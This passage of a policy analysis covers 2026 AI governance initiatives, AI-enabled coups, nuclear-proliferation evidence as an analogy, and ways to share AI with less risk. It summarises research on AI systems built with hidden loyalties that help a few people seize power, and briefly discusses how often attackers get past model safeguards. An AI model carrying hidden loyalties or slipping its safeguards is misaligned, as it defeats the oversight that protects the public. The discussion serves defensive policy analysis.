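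The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was responsible for recommendations. Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to UN News. This is good evidence that the UN can widen participation, but it doesn't show whether the newcomers will accept inspections, because nobody has yet asked them to.

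China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian members. By August it had 38 founders, none from the G7 or the European Union.

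Founding members still have to ratify the agreement. China was the first to do so, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report on a Chinese foreign ministry briefing in November. Russia's government accepted it later that month (Vesti.ru, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*).

WAICO's members are formally more equal than those of most groups of AI powers. Each has one vote, and if they can't reach consensus, two-thirds can decide, which would take 26 votes with 38 members. But Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, notes that equal votes don't guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters is in China, there is no permanent independent scientific body, and no rule limits how much of the budget one donor may provide. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and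 members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. She describes work on common standards, training and joint projects, but no limit on what a member may build.

At the Bridgetown summit in Barbados on 23 November, the last major meeting of the year, Guterres asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips, and called for more investment in AI in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' final declaration as a political appeal with no firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

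| Initiative | Support | What supporters must do about dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel, February | 117 votes for its members | Nothing; the panel assesses evidence |
| Geneva dialogue, July | Open to every UN member | Nothing; it is a forum |
| WAICO, July | 38 founding states by August | Cooperate on safety, with no known limit on their own models |
| Norwegian and Finnish call to control frontier AI, September | 32 states and the European Commission | Nothing binding; it is a political call |
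| Bridgetown call, November | The summit's hosts; other supporters unclear | Nothing binding; talks may follow |

None of these initiatives bound anyone to a limit on dangerous AI, but some could lead to a binding one. The Norwegian and Finnish call is aimed at frontier models (the number of signatories comes from Head Topics), and a second Global Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

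These events support the legitimacy argument's claim that governments want to take part, but they are weak evidence for its next step, that taking part makes states accept burdensome rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI "on its own terms", and she also reported support for keeping frontier models under human control. These aims conflict if any country chooses to build or use a model that is not under human control.

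### How many countries have to agree

The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so an agreement between them could cover most frontier training, while an agreement among all other countries could cover at most a tenth. To stop a dangerous training run next year, getting either the United States or China to sign would matter more than getting a hundred countries without large clusters to sign.

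A two-country agreement would become less effective over time. If algorithms keep improving as fast as they did in image recognition, work that needs a computing cluster today could run on one a tenth of the size in about two and a half years. More countries have, or could rent, a cluster that small. The two countries would then need support from states they had left out of the talks, and those states might resent having been excluded.

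A large forum may produce only weak rules. Ressa told reporters that when forty experts have to agree, they "build toward the center", and she called the panel's findings the minimum that all its members accepted. Scientists can settle some disagreements with evidence, but governments bargaining over inspections have conflicting interests. A rule that needs every state's consent can be no stricter than the most reluctant one will accept.

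An agreement to limit training needs strict rules, but a few states with large computing clusters can negotiate it. Agreements on reporting incidents and catching smugglers need many countries, though their rules can be fairly simple. Sharing benefits with a hundred countries could help with reporting and policing while doing almost nothing to persuade the two leading countries to accept mutual limits.

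### When benefits become a threat

When a leading state can withdraw a benefit it shares, it gains power over the recipient, which it could use for purposes other than safety. GovAI lists dependence among the main drawbacks of benefit sharing for states that want to choose their own path, and notes that frontier states may see that dependence as an advantage.

The United States has prepared to use access to AI in this way. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* relays a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI cooperation. In it, the department warns that joining rival initiatives is incompatible with membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group formed to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. The letter doesn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that partners "can't have it both ways". Reuters could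 not establish when the letter would be sent.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, Kazakhstan's government hoped the American partnership would bring investment, technology and AI infrastructure. Sytnik notes that neither group forbids its members to join the other, so the draft would punish Kazakhstan for joining both, which broke no formal rule.

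Leaders who use their influence to demand loyalty have less of it left for safety. If Kazakhstan expects to lose American benefits for staying in WAICO, it has none left to lose by refusing an inspection, so *B* in the earlier condition falls to zero. Threatening to withdraw benefits could also divide the world into blocs that don't tell each other about accidents, and let a developer banned in one bloc move to the other.

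Conditions are not always harmfully coercive. When a donor requires a ministry to report serious failures, the reports protect other countries too, and O'Keefe's plan would not work without such demands. One useful test is whether the leader accepts the same rule. A requirement that everyone's frontier models undergo testing passes this test, unlike a requirement to avoid a rival's organisation.

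The United States had earlier tried to set general conditions for chip sales. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which sorted every country into one of three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. By May the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A government that had changed its policies to qualify for chips under the rule would have learned that a new president could withdraw the terms.

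China's offers have so far been modest. Sytnik lists 5,000 training places for developing countries, centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, none of which adds much to the danger of misuse. Some members want far more. At WAICO's first meeting, an Iranian official called for non-discriminatory and affordable access to computing power and AI models for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. If China gave this access to every member regardless of conduct, it would have nothing left to offer in return for good behaviour. China may not agree to do so, because it has been considering restricting foreign access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business.

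### Power in very few hands

Even if sharing AI won no support for global rules, it might prevent a different catastrophe, in which a small group uses AI to take power and keep it. Guterres said at Bridgetown that power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". Influence over markets and elections is already serious, but it would become a global catastrophic risk if it let a few people rule much of the world by force, with no way to remove them.

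*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how AI could help a few people seize power. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many other people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that protection. The report describes three dangers. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others then trust with weapons or government work. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking, persuasion or designing weapons.

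A calculation with invented numbers, not taken from their report, shows how replacing people with AI could make a coup easier. Suppose a coup needs ten groups to cooperate, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If AI can replace seven of the groups, the plotters need only three, and the chance that all three cooperate is 0.7^3, or about 34%.

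Such a regime might also last longer than earlier dictatorships. Many dictators fell because their guards or generals turned on them, and machines that reliably obeyed one person would not do that. But this danger depends on AI systems much more capable and obedient than those of 2026. No system can yet run an army or a ministry, and the lack of control that worries safety researchers would also make the machines risky for the plotters.

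Everyday use of hosted models does little to check concentrated power, because the provider stays in control and can keep a stronger model for itself. If the provider had built a hidden loyalty into the model, every government using it would be exposed to that loyalty. If a hundred more countries paid for one company's model, the company would earn more and could threaten more governments with a cut-off.

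Open weights offer a better check, because nobody can withdraw them and outsiders can search them for hidden behaviour. But open-weight models are usually behind the frontier, and a given delay matters more when progress is faster. If the best systems double in some ability every four months, a model that is six months behind has about a third of the leader's ability. If the doubling time falls to one month, a model six months behind has less than a fiftieth.

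Owning large computing capacity helps more, since a country can then run many copies of a model to defend its networks and check a foreign supplier's claims. Only a second frontier developer could match the leader's best system, but that would bring back the danger of a race and add another holder who might release something harmful. Several countries could instead share control of one project, so that none could use its most powerful systems without the others' consent. This would let them check each other without adding a competitor, although they would have to trust whoever guarded the machines.

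It also matters who holds the capability inside each country. A coup in a leading AI state would first threaten that state's legislature, courts and armed forces, so they would need capable AI and independent experts more urgently than foreign governments would. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend sharing capabilities among several independent bodies.

The same concern applies to countries that receive AI. Ressa told reporters that 74% of the world's people live under autocratic rule. If a donor gives an autocrat's interior ministry AI that can do the work of police officers and censors, one more state can check foreign companies, but the ruler depends on fewer people at home. Sharing some of that capacity with universities, courts, auditors and local companies would spread power more widely, though the ruler may block it.

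## What sharing civil nuclear technology did to the spread of nuclear weapons

Nobody can yet measure how the spread of advanced AI to dozens of countries would affect global risk, but researchers have spent years on a similar question about nuclear technology. Since the 1950s, countries that could build reactors have helped others build them, and a few of the recipients later made nuclear weapons. The records cover about 150 countries and half a century, and are the closest available test of whether sharing a technology's peaceful uses also spreads its destructive ones.

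### Reactors in return for no bombs

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on civil nuclear technology in 1953, under the name "Atoms for Peace". Ten years later, President John F. Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could rise steeply within a decade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent this. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to develop or acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. In return, these states keep the right to civil nuclear technology and can get help with it. IAEA Bulletin (2005), a magazine of the agency, lists civil cooperation, verified non-proliferation and disarmament as the treaty's three pillars.

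The bargain has an obvious weakness, because civil and military programmes can use the same equipment. Most power reactors run on slightly enriched uranium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it further for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium as a by-product, which a reprocessing plant can extract from the used fuel. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) sets out three ways critics think an energy programme could lead to weapons. The programme could supply trained scientists and bomb material, create a nuclear bureaucracy that wants a larger role, or give a government an innocent reason to buy sensitive equipment.

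### Evidence that help spreads weapons

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009), a statistical study of civil nuclear cooperation agreements, found that states that received civil nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them. This was true even of help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

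The main weakness of this study is that an agreement may lead to very little. Miller counts more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Denmark, Ireland and New Zealand, that signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical aid, which is more widely available than help from any single country. According to Miller's summary, they linked weapons activity to aid for the fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use. But countries request this aid, so a government that already wants a bomb may ask for more of it.

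In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked only at what he calls sensitive assistance. A country received this if another state helped it design or build a bomb, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. He found twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

Much of the value of this help was the practical skill it passed on. Centrifuges for enriching uranium spin at about the speed of sound, and inexperienced engineers often crash them. When China gave Pakistan enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Iraq tried several enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 and repeatedly failed.

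Kroenig followed 156 countries year by year with a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it. He controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, political system and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the chance of acquiring the bomb by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among states that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

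These figures are very uncertain. Kroenig's standard error for the first one implies a 95% range from about twice the risk to 28 times. Only nine countries had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The result holds if he removes any one of the three but loses statistical significance if he removes any two.

Kroenig also tested whether help with building ordinary research or power reactors made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries that received this help were, if anything, less likely to acquire them. He suggests that the treaty's bargain may be working.

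### Evidence that energy programmes rarely lead to weapons

Miller compared how often countries with and without power reactors began weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000, whether or not a foreign country had helped to build the reactors. The numbers of new programmes in the table are calculated from his percentages. A country-year is one country observed for one year.

| Power reactors | Country-years | New weapons programmes | Yearly chance |
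|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Countries with reactors were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme under the first definition and more likely under the second, but the second result rests on four cases. One of them is Iran, whose reactor project was at a standstill when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the difference is far from statistically significant. When Miller allowed for wealth and industry, countries with a reactor operating or under construction had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

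He then asked whether an energy programme helped countries that were already trying to build a bomb. Four of the nine such countries with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. This comparison is also fragile. North Korea briefly had foreign-built power reactors under construction, and counting it as having an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

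Miller argues that a civil programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. It gives foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies more to watch. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programme 15% of the time when the country had an energy programme and 52% when it did not. They overestimated it 48% of the time when the country had an energy programme and 15% when it did not, so they were right about equally often in both groups. Energy programmes seem to have made the analysts more suspicious but not more accurate. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with an energy programme pursued weapons, and in 9% of the years in which a country without one did.

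A civil nuclear programme also gives a country more to lose if it seeks weapons. In the 1940s, Sweden planned to produce plutonium for bombs as a by-product of nuclear power. By the early 1960s, its officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, but Sweden would have to buy the fuel from the United States and accept American inspections. Taiwan faced a similar choice in 1977. Most officials at one meeting thought Taiwan had to accept American demands, because it expected nuclear plants to supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

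This restraint depends on suppliers being willing to impose it. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes, and the last three had used those programmes to justify building plants that made bomb material. The United States never threatened France with sanctions, and it waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests seemed more important.

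Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil nuclear help can seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. His evidence is Yugoslavia, which considered building a bomb but never did. If he is right, such help could slow a weapons programme even without sanctions, but one country is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as help.

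| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements of many kinds | More pursuit and acquisition of weapons |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA technical aid | More weapons activity where the aid concerned the fuel cycle |
| Kroenig | Bomb designs, bomb material, and enrichment or reprocessing plants | About eight times the risk of acquisition |
| Kroenig, extra test | Help with building reactors | The same or lower risk of acquisition |
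| Miller | Power reactors in operation or under construction | No clear effect on pursuit or acquisition |

Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree about reactors. Kroenig's results suggest that a supplier can share them fairly safely if it withholds enrichment and reprocessing, whereas Fuhrmann's suggest that every kind of help carries some danger. *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses to Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* from four researchers, including Kroenig, and appeared in the same journal.

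Countries that already want weapons may also seek more civil nuclear help. Suppose 10 of 100 countries want a bomb. Eight of those ten sign civil nuclear agreements, as do 20 of the other 90. Half of the ten start weapons programmes, with or without an agreement, and none of the other 90 do. Four of the 28 countries with agreements then start a programme (14%), compared with one of the 72 without (1.4%). The agreements appear to multiply the risk by ten, although they have no effect.

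This worry is realistic, because France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started weapons programmes. Suppliers also choose recipients selectively. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civil agreements and found that suppliers signed them mainly for strategic reasons. They may therefore help friendly states that face dangerous enemies, which are also the states with most reason to want a bomb. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing each recipient with the most similar country that had received no sensitive help. The estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%, but this method can't correct for a secret wish for weapons that doesn't show up in the data.

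All these problems are worse because the outcome is rare. With nine acquisitions and about fifteen new weapons programmes, classifying one or two countries differently can change a result. Miller's failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that there is none, and Kroenig's 711% figure is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Even so, the kind of technology shared probably mattered more than the number of recipients. Miller lists 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons, so refusing them reactors would have prevented no bombs. Of Kroenig's twelve recipients of sensitive assistance, three had nuclear weapons by 2000 and a fourth, North Korea, tested one in 2006. Without that assistance, up to four countries might have been delayed or stopped.

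The number of recipients matters more once the technology is sensitive, because each recipient can become a supplier. The Soviet Union helped China, China helped Pakistan, and Pakistan helped Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Forty countries able, nine armed

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, according to an estimate that Stafford and Trager cite, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager think the Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civil nuclear technology helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to forgo nuclear weapons. This is plausible, but Egypt may also have gone without them because it couldn't get the help it needed. Kroenig reports that the Soviet Union and then China refused its requests for sensitive nuclear assistance in the 1960s.

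Alliances also explain part of the gap, because a country that trusts a nuclear-armed ally to defend it has less need for its own bomb. Kroenig's estimate implies that such an alliance cuts the risk of acquiring weapons by more than 80%, although the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to acquire weapons, but this may partly be because states that never wanted them were more willing to join.

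Many of these causes operated together. Japan had American protection, strong public opposition to nuclear weapons, and an electricity industry that feared losing its imported fuel. South Korea and Taiwan faced threats to both their security guarantees and their nuclear supplies. The gap between the 40 states capable of building nuclear weapons and the nine that have them shows that many capable states hold back, but not how much the offer of civil technology contributed to their restraint.

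Some research suggests that being able to build a nuclear bomb can give a country leverage in negotiations or deter attacks, even if it never builds one. Miller cites data showing that 21 countries have developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Civil sharing may therefore have left more countries close to a bomb, even if it created few new nuclear powers.

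### How far the comparison with AI holds

Inspectors can measure nuclear material. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are enough for a basic bomb, so a missing quantity of that size is a warning. Copying an AI model's weights gives no such warning, because the original stays in place. Chips are more like nuclear material, since inspectors can count them.

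Reactors also need regular deliveries of fuel, which give the supplier lasting leverage over the recipient. When Miller wrote, twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 had nuclear power. A provider of hosted AI has even more leverage than a fuel supplier, a chip supplier has less, and a developer that releases open weights has none. Miller's finding that dependence can restrain a government therefore probably applies to hosted access and partly to chips. As with reactors, the restraint would weaken if the recipient could switch suppliers.

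The nuclear studies also cover only states. Sanctions work on a government that needs electricity and foreign trade, but they have little effect on a terrorist who has already downloaded a model. Most states able to build nuclear weapons have not done so, but even if most individuals showed similar restraint, a few exceptions could be enough for a disaster. The nuclear record is therefore some evidence about national frontier projects and large data centres, but almost none about what individuals would do with open weights.

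Nuclear suppliers can try to separate reactors from the plants that make bomb material. Kroenig admits that the line is often fuzzy in practice, but most experts agree roughly where it lies. General-purpose AI has no such line, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an attacker. The nearest equivalents to an enrichment plant are unpublished frontier weights, private training methods and very large clusters, although all three also have civil uses. A program that only reads eye scans, by contrast, is further from a weapon than any reactor. The finding that the kind of technology matters more than the number of recipients still holds at these two extremes, but gives little guidance on the capable general models in between.

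The treaty's bargain is also harder to copy for AI because the same model can have both civil and military uses. Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its nuclear electricity, but a state that gave up frontier AI would lose some of its civil benefits too. Stafford and Trager point out that an almost finished nuclear weapon has little value, whereas AI research brings economic gains along the way. A leader in AI would therefore have to offer more in return for restraint than nuclear suppliers did.

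Nuclear weapons also spread slowly enough for diplomacy to respond. France began giving Israel sensitive help in 1959, and Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. American intelligence spotted North Korea's reactor in 1982, and the United States took until 1992 to organise international action against it. Sanctions that took years to agree could still affect a state building its own frontier AI industry, but would come too late to stop a published model from spreading.

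Even publishing a model does not spread every ability at once. Practical skill probably still limits the misuse of biology, as the laboratory trial with novices suggested, just as it limited Iraq's attempts to enrich uranium. Sending experienced engineers abroad to teach frontier training methods would be closer to the help Chinese technicians gave in Pakistan than releasing a model for download would be. Kroenig's finding that direct help with the hardest steps is especially dangerous therefore probably applies to AI, although his 711% figure does not.

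Deliberate policy also partly explains why the link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons was weak. Miller suggests that the old fear that reactors would lead to weapons was to some extent a self-defeating prophecy, because it led governments to impose inspections, watch for secret programmes and threaten sanctions. In 1978 the United States began requiring recipients of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which most of the main exporters belong, adopted a similar requirement in 1992. The nuclear record is therefore mostly evidence about sharing that came with conditions and penalties, which most AI aid does not yet have.

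## Ways of sharing AI that limit the danger

Nuclear suppliers could choose which equipment to provide, require inspections and keep control of the fuel. AI suppliers have similar choices, and keeping control is easier for them because they can let people use a model without giving them a copy.

### Hosted access and staged release

With hosted access, software can screen each request before the model answers and each answer before the customer sees it. Investigators can search the logs for suspicious patterns and close accounts. GovAI adds that a provider can limit how far customers change the model's behaviour, which makes its safeguards harder to remove.

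The filters are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 7% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would succeed 97% of the time with 50 attempts, but only 19% of the time if the provider closed the account after three. Closing accounts quickly may therefore matter as much as better filters, although an attacker can open new ones.

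Providers find it harder to monitor a customer, such as a ministry, that serves thousands of people through one account. The ministry could attach an anonymous number to each user's requests, so that the provider can report a suspicious user and the ministry can block that person without closing the whole service. Investigators also need to understand the users' language, especially since safeguards are easier to bypass in some languages.

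A competitor can also copy a hosted model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that widely used models may be difficult to protect from such imitation.

A developer can limit the danger further by releasing a model in stages. It might give the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, then sell hosted access, and publish the weights last or never. The defenders' head start lasts only until somebody else releases a comparable model:

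*Head start = the developer's own delay or the time until others catch up, whichever is shorter*

Open-weight models are so close behind the best closed ones that one developer's decision to delay release usually gives defenders only months to prepare. If a developer plans to wait a year but a rival publishes similar weights after five months, defenders get five months. People also adopt published models quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were general-purpose models less than a year old.

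### Narrow tools and cash

A supplier can also share a tool that does only one job. A program that looks for tuberculosis on X-rays can't write malware, even if a criminal steals it. GovAI therefore suggests that donors fund such applications without waiting for agreement on harder questions.

But the safety of a narrow tool depends on its task. A program that designs proteins, for example, could help someone design a toxin. Many products that look narrow are also general models instructed to discuss only one subject. A user who gets around those instructions may be able to use the model's other abilities, so a donor needs to know whether a product runs on a general model.

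Giving cash does not transfer any technology, and recipients may prefer it because they can spend it on whatever they need. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if those profits became enormous. GovAI notes that companies might break such a promise once it became expensive, unless it was legally binding from the start. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but reports by early 2025 suggested that it planned to drop this arrangement.

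Governments could tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid, but their record on aid is poor. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Money also does little for a government that mainly fears depending on foreign technology, unless it spends the money on its own technology.

### Shared computing and limits in chips

A group of countries could pool its computing power, much as European states share the particle physics laboratory CERN. GovAI suggests that the pool's operator classify what users are running, to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. The operator could look at how many chips a job uses, for how long, and how much the chips communicate, without reading the data.

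If the operator must approve any job that uses more than 500 chips for a week (3,500 chip-days), a customer could still run 400 chips for 90 days (36,000 chip-days) without approval. The operator would also need to limit each customer's total use and share records with other operators, in case a customer splits the work between them. Even then, the checks would mainly catch large training runs, because someone who uses a few chips to run a downloaded model for an attack looks much like any other small customer.

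The operator can rent out the machines by giving users direct control of virtual computers, which suits experts who want to try unusual methods, or by offering ready-made tools for building applications. The ready-made tools probably make checking easier because they allow fewer kinds of work, but users learn less about building models from them.

Designers could instead build the limits into the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that check their own location. A chip might also stop working when its licence expires, or connect to only a certain number of others. GovAI describes versions whose rules could change after the sale, but judged in early 2025 that these needed substantial research into whether they would work and what harm they might do. Owners could tamper with their chips, and existing chips without the limits would stay in use. A government might also suspect that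 a foreign-controlled chip could spy on it or shut down in a crisis. If the supplier can turn a chip off remotely, the owner has little more independence than with hosted access.

### Money for the people who check

A donor can tie an AI transfer to funding for testing and incident response. For instance, it could pay for a pilot in ten clinics and fund the other clinics only after local evaluators have tested the service and someone has agreed to answer emergency calls. This reduces failures more than it reduces misuse, although the same team could notice a stolen account.

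Few countries already have such people. At the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called for comparable assessments, shared lessons from serious incidents and more capacity to test AI locally (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

If the proposed $3 billion fund reserved a tenth of its money for this work and split that tenth equally among 118 countries, each would get about $2.5 million, which could pay a small team for several years. The arrangement would fail if the grant ended while the AI system was still in use, or if the evaluators left for better-paid jobs at the companies they were checking.

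### A health ministry chooses

Suppose a health ministry wants to help 2,000 nurses in rural clinics with questions about symptoms and medicines, and to get early warning of epidemics. It could use a hosted frontier model, adapt an open-weight model or train a narrow model.

If each nurse asks 20 questions a day for 250 working days, the service handles 10 million questions a year. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text. GovAI gives an early-2025 price of about $18 for a million input tokens and a million output tokens. At that price, the hosted model would cost $180,000 a year if each question and each answer were 1,000 tokens long.

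To use invented figures, running an open-weight model might cost the ministry $100,000 for rented machines and $90,000 for three engineers, about the same as using a hosted model. But if the nurses asked only a quarter as many questions, the hosted bill would fall to $45,000, while the ministry's own system would still cost about $190,000.

| | Hosted frontier model | Adapted open-weight model | Narrow model |
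|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low at first, then rises with use | Machines and engineers, even when use is low | Mostly collecting and labelling data |
| Control | The provider sets the rules and may see sensitive questions | The ministry sets the rules and can keep data at home | The ministry controls almost everything |
| Dependence | High: access can end overnight | Lower, though the ministry needs machines and, later, better models | Low, if its staff can maintain it |
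| Misuse potential | Powerful, but the provider can watch and stop users | Weaker, but nobody outside can stop its use | Very small for this task |
| Correcting faults | The provider can fix every copy at once, but the ministry must wait | The ministry can retrain it, but must test and install each change | The ministry can retrain it on new cases if it has the staff |

Xinhua reports that the panel advises choosing the technology according to the problem, the available resources and national priorities. The ministry could use a general model for the nurses, whose questions are too varied for a narrow one. For epidemic warnings, it could train a narrow model to compare this week's fever cases in each district with the usual number.

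The choice between the two general models depends partly on the clinics' internet connections. A nurse can't use a hosted model without a working connection, but a small open-weight model might run on a computer in the building. If the connections are good, the hosted model may give better answers, though the ministry would have to test both in the nurses' language.

The ministry's choice between the open-weight model and the hosted one makes little difference to global catastrophic risk. The open-weight model is already public, so the ministry's use of it adds almost no risk. The hosted model is more capable, so a stolen login could be more useful to an attacker, but the provider can close the account.

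The ministry could also keep an open-weight model in reserve. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of suddenly losing the hosted service, which would do $4 million of harm to patients and clinics. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. If the reserve would prevent three-quarters of that harm, it is worth up to $150,000 a year, and it should cost less than a full second service because it is mostly idle.

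### Withdrawal or independence

This compromise works for the ministry because an older model is good enough in an emergency. It would not satisfy a government that needs the newest model, for instance to find flaws in its power grid before attackers do.

A supplier that can cut off a dangerous user can also cut off a government for political reasons. GovAI describes two ways a leading state could exploit this power. The state could restrict technology that would have spread through trade anyway, then demand concessions for lifting the restrictions. Or it could offer generous access, wait until public services relied on it, then threaten to withdraw it. The American order of June 2026 had a different purpose, but it showed how suddenly access can end.

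Governments that fear losing access to a supplier's AI models have a reason to build their own. Publishing the weights would remove that fear, but the supplier could then no longer stop misuse. Every supplier therefore has to accept either some uncontrolled use or some distrust from the countries it serves.

The conflict is easier to manage if the supplier has separate rules for cutting off users and countries. It can usually stop misuse by closing particular accounts, without excluding a whole country. A treaty could let the supplier suspend an individual account immediately, but require a year's notice and an independent review before it cut off a country. The treaty could also require the supplier to keep an older model available during a dispute.

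Such a treaty would be weakest when the government using the model was itself the danger. Suppliers would probably insist on an exception for urgent security threats. A broad exception could cover an order like the American one, while a narrow exception might force a company to keep serving a government that was preparing an attack. An independent panel could review an emergency cut-off within days, but it could not restore access if the supplier's government refused.

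Several states could host copies of the same model, so that no single host could cut anyone off. If each of three hosts independently had a 5% chance of excluding a given country in a year, the chance that all three would exclude it that year would be about 0.01%. But each copy is another target for thieves. If each site had a 2% yearly chance of having the model's weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would rise from 2% with one site to almost 6% with three. Closing a dangerous account would also require all three hosts to act, unless they agreed that any one of them could suspend an individual user everywhere.

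Using multiple hosts therefore makes more sense for a model whose theft would do little harm. For a dangerous frontier model, the extra independence might not be worth the extra risk.

### A Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues propose the Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership between governments and companies. It would develop advanced AI or buy it from existing laboratories, and provide access to it. Several of the proposal's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would be among the obvious suppliers.

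One precedent is Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poorer countries. A similar body for AI could bargain for lower prices and pay for models in neglected languages. Another precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, which holds reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. It gives them a backup without giving each one an enrichment plant, and hosted access could do something similar for AI. But a model held in reserve may be far behind the frontier within months, unlike stored uranium, which remains useful for years.

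The Collaborative could spread useful technology to people whom companies neglect, or it could give a broad coalition legitimate control of very powerful AI. The coalition could offer access as a reward for accepting strict rules, as *Chips for Peace* also proposes. It could also study dangerous abilities early and use its models to repair critical infrastructure. Its existence might make individual states less afraid of falling behind in a race.

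Ho and colleagues have serious doubts about both aims. Access alone may do little for poor communities, because they also need the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use the technology, which economists call absorptive capacity. Building this capacity would take substantial resources, and it is unclear whether a new AI body would do more good than other development programmes.

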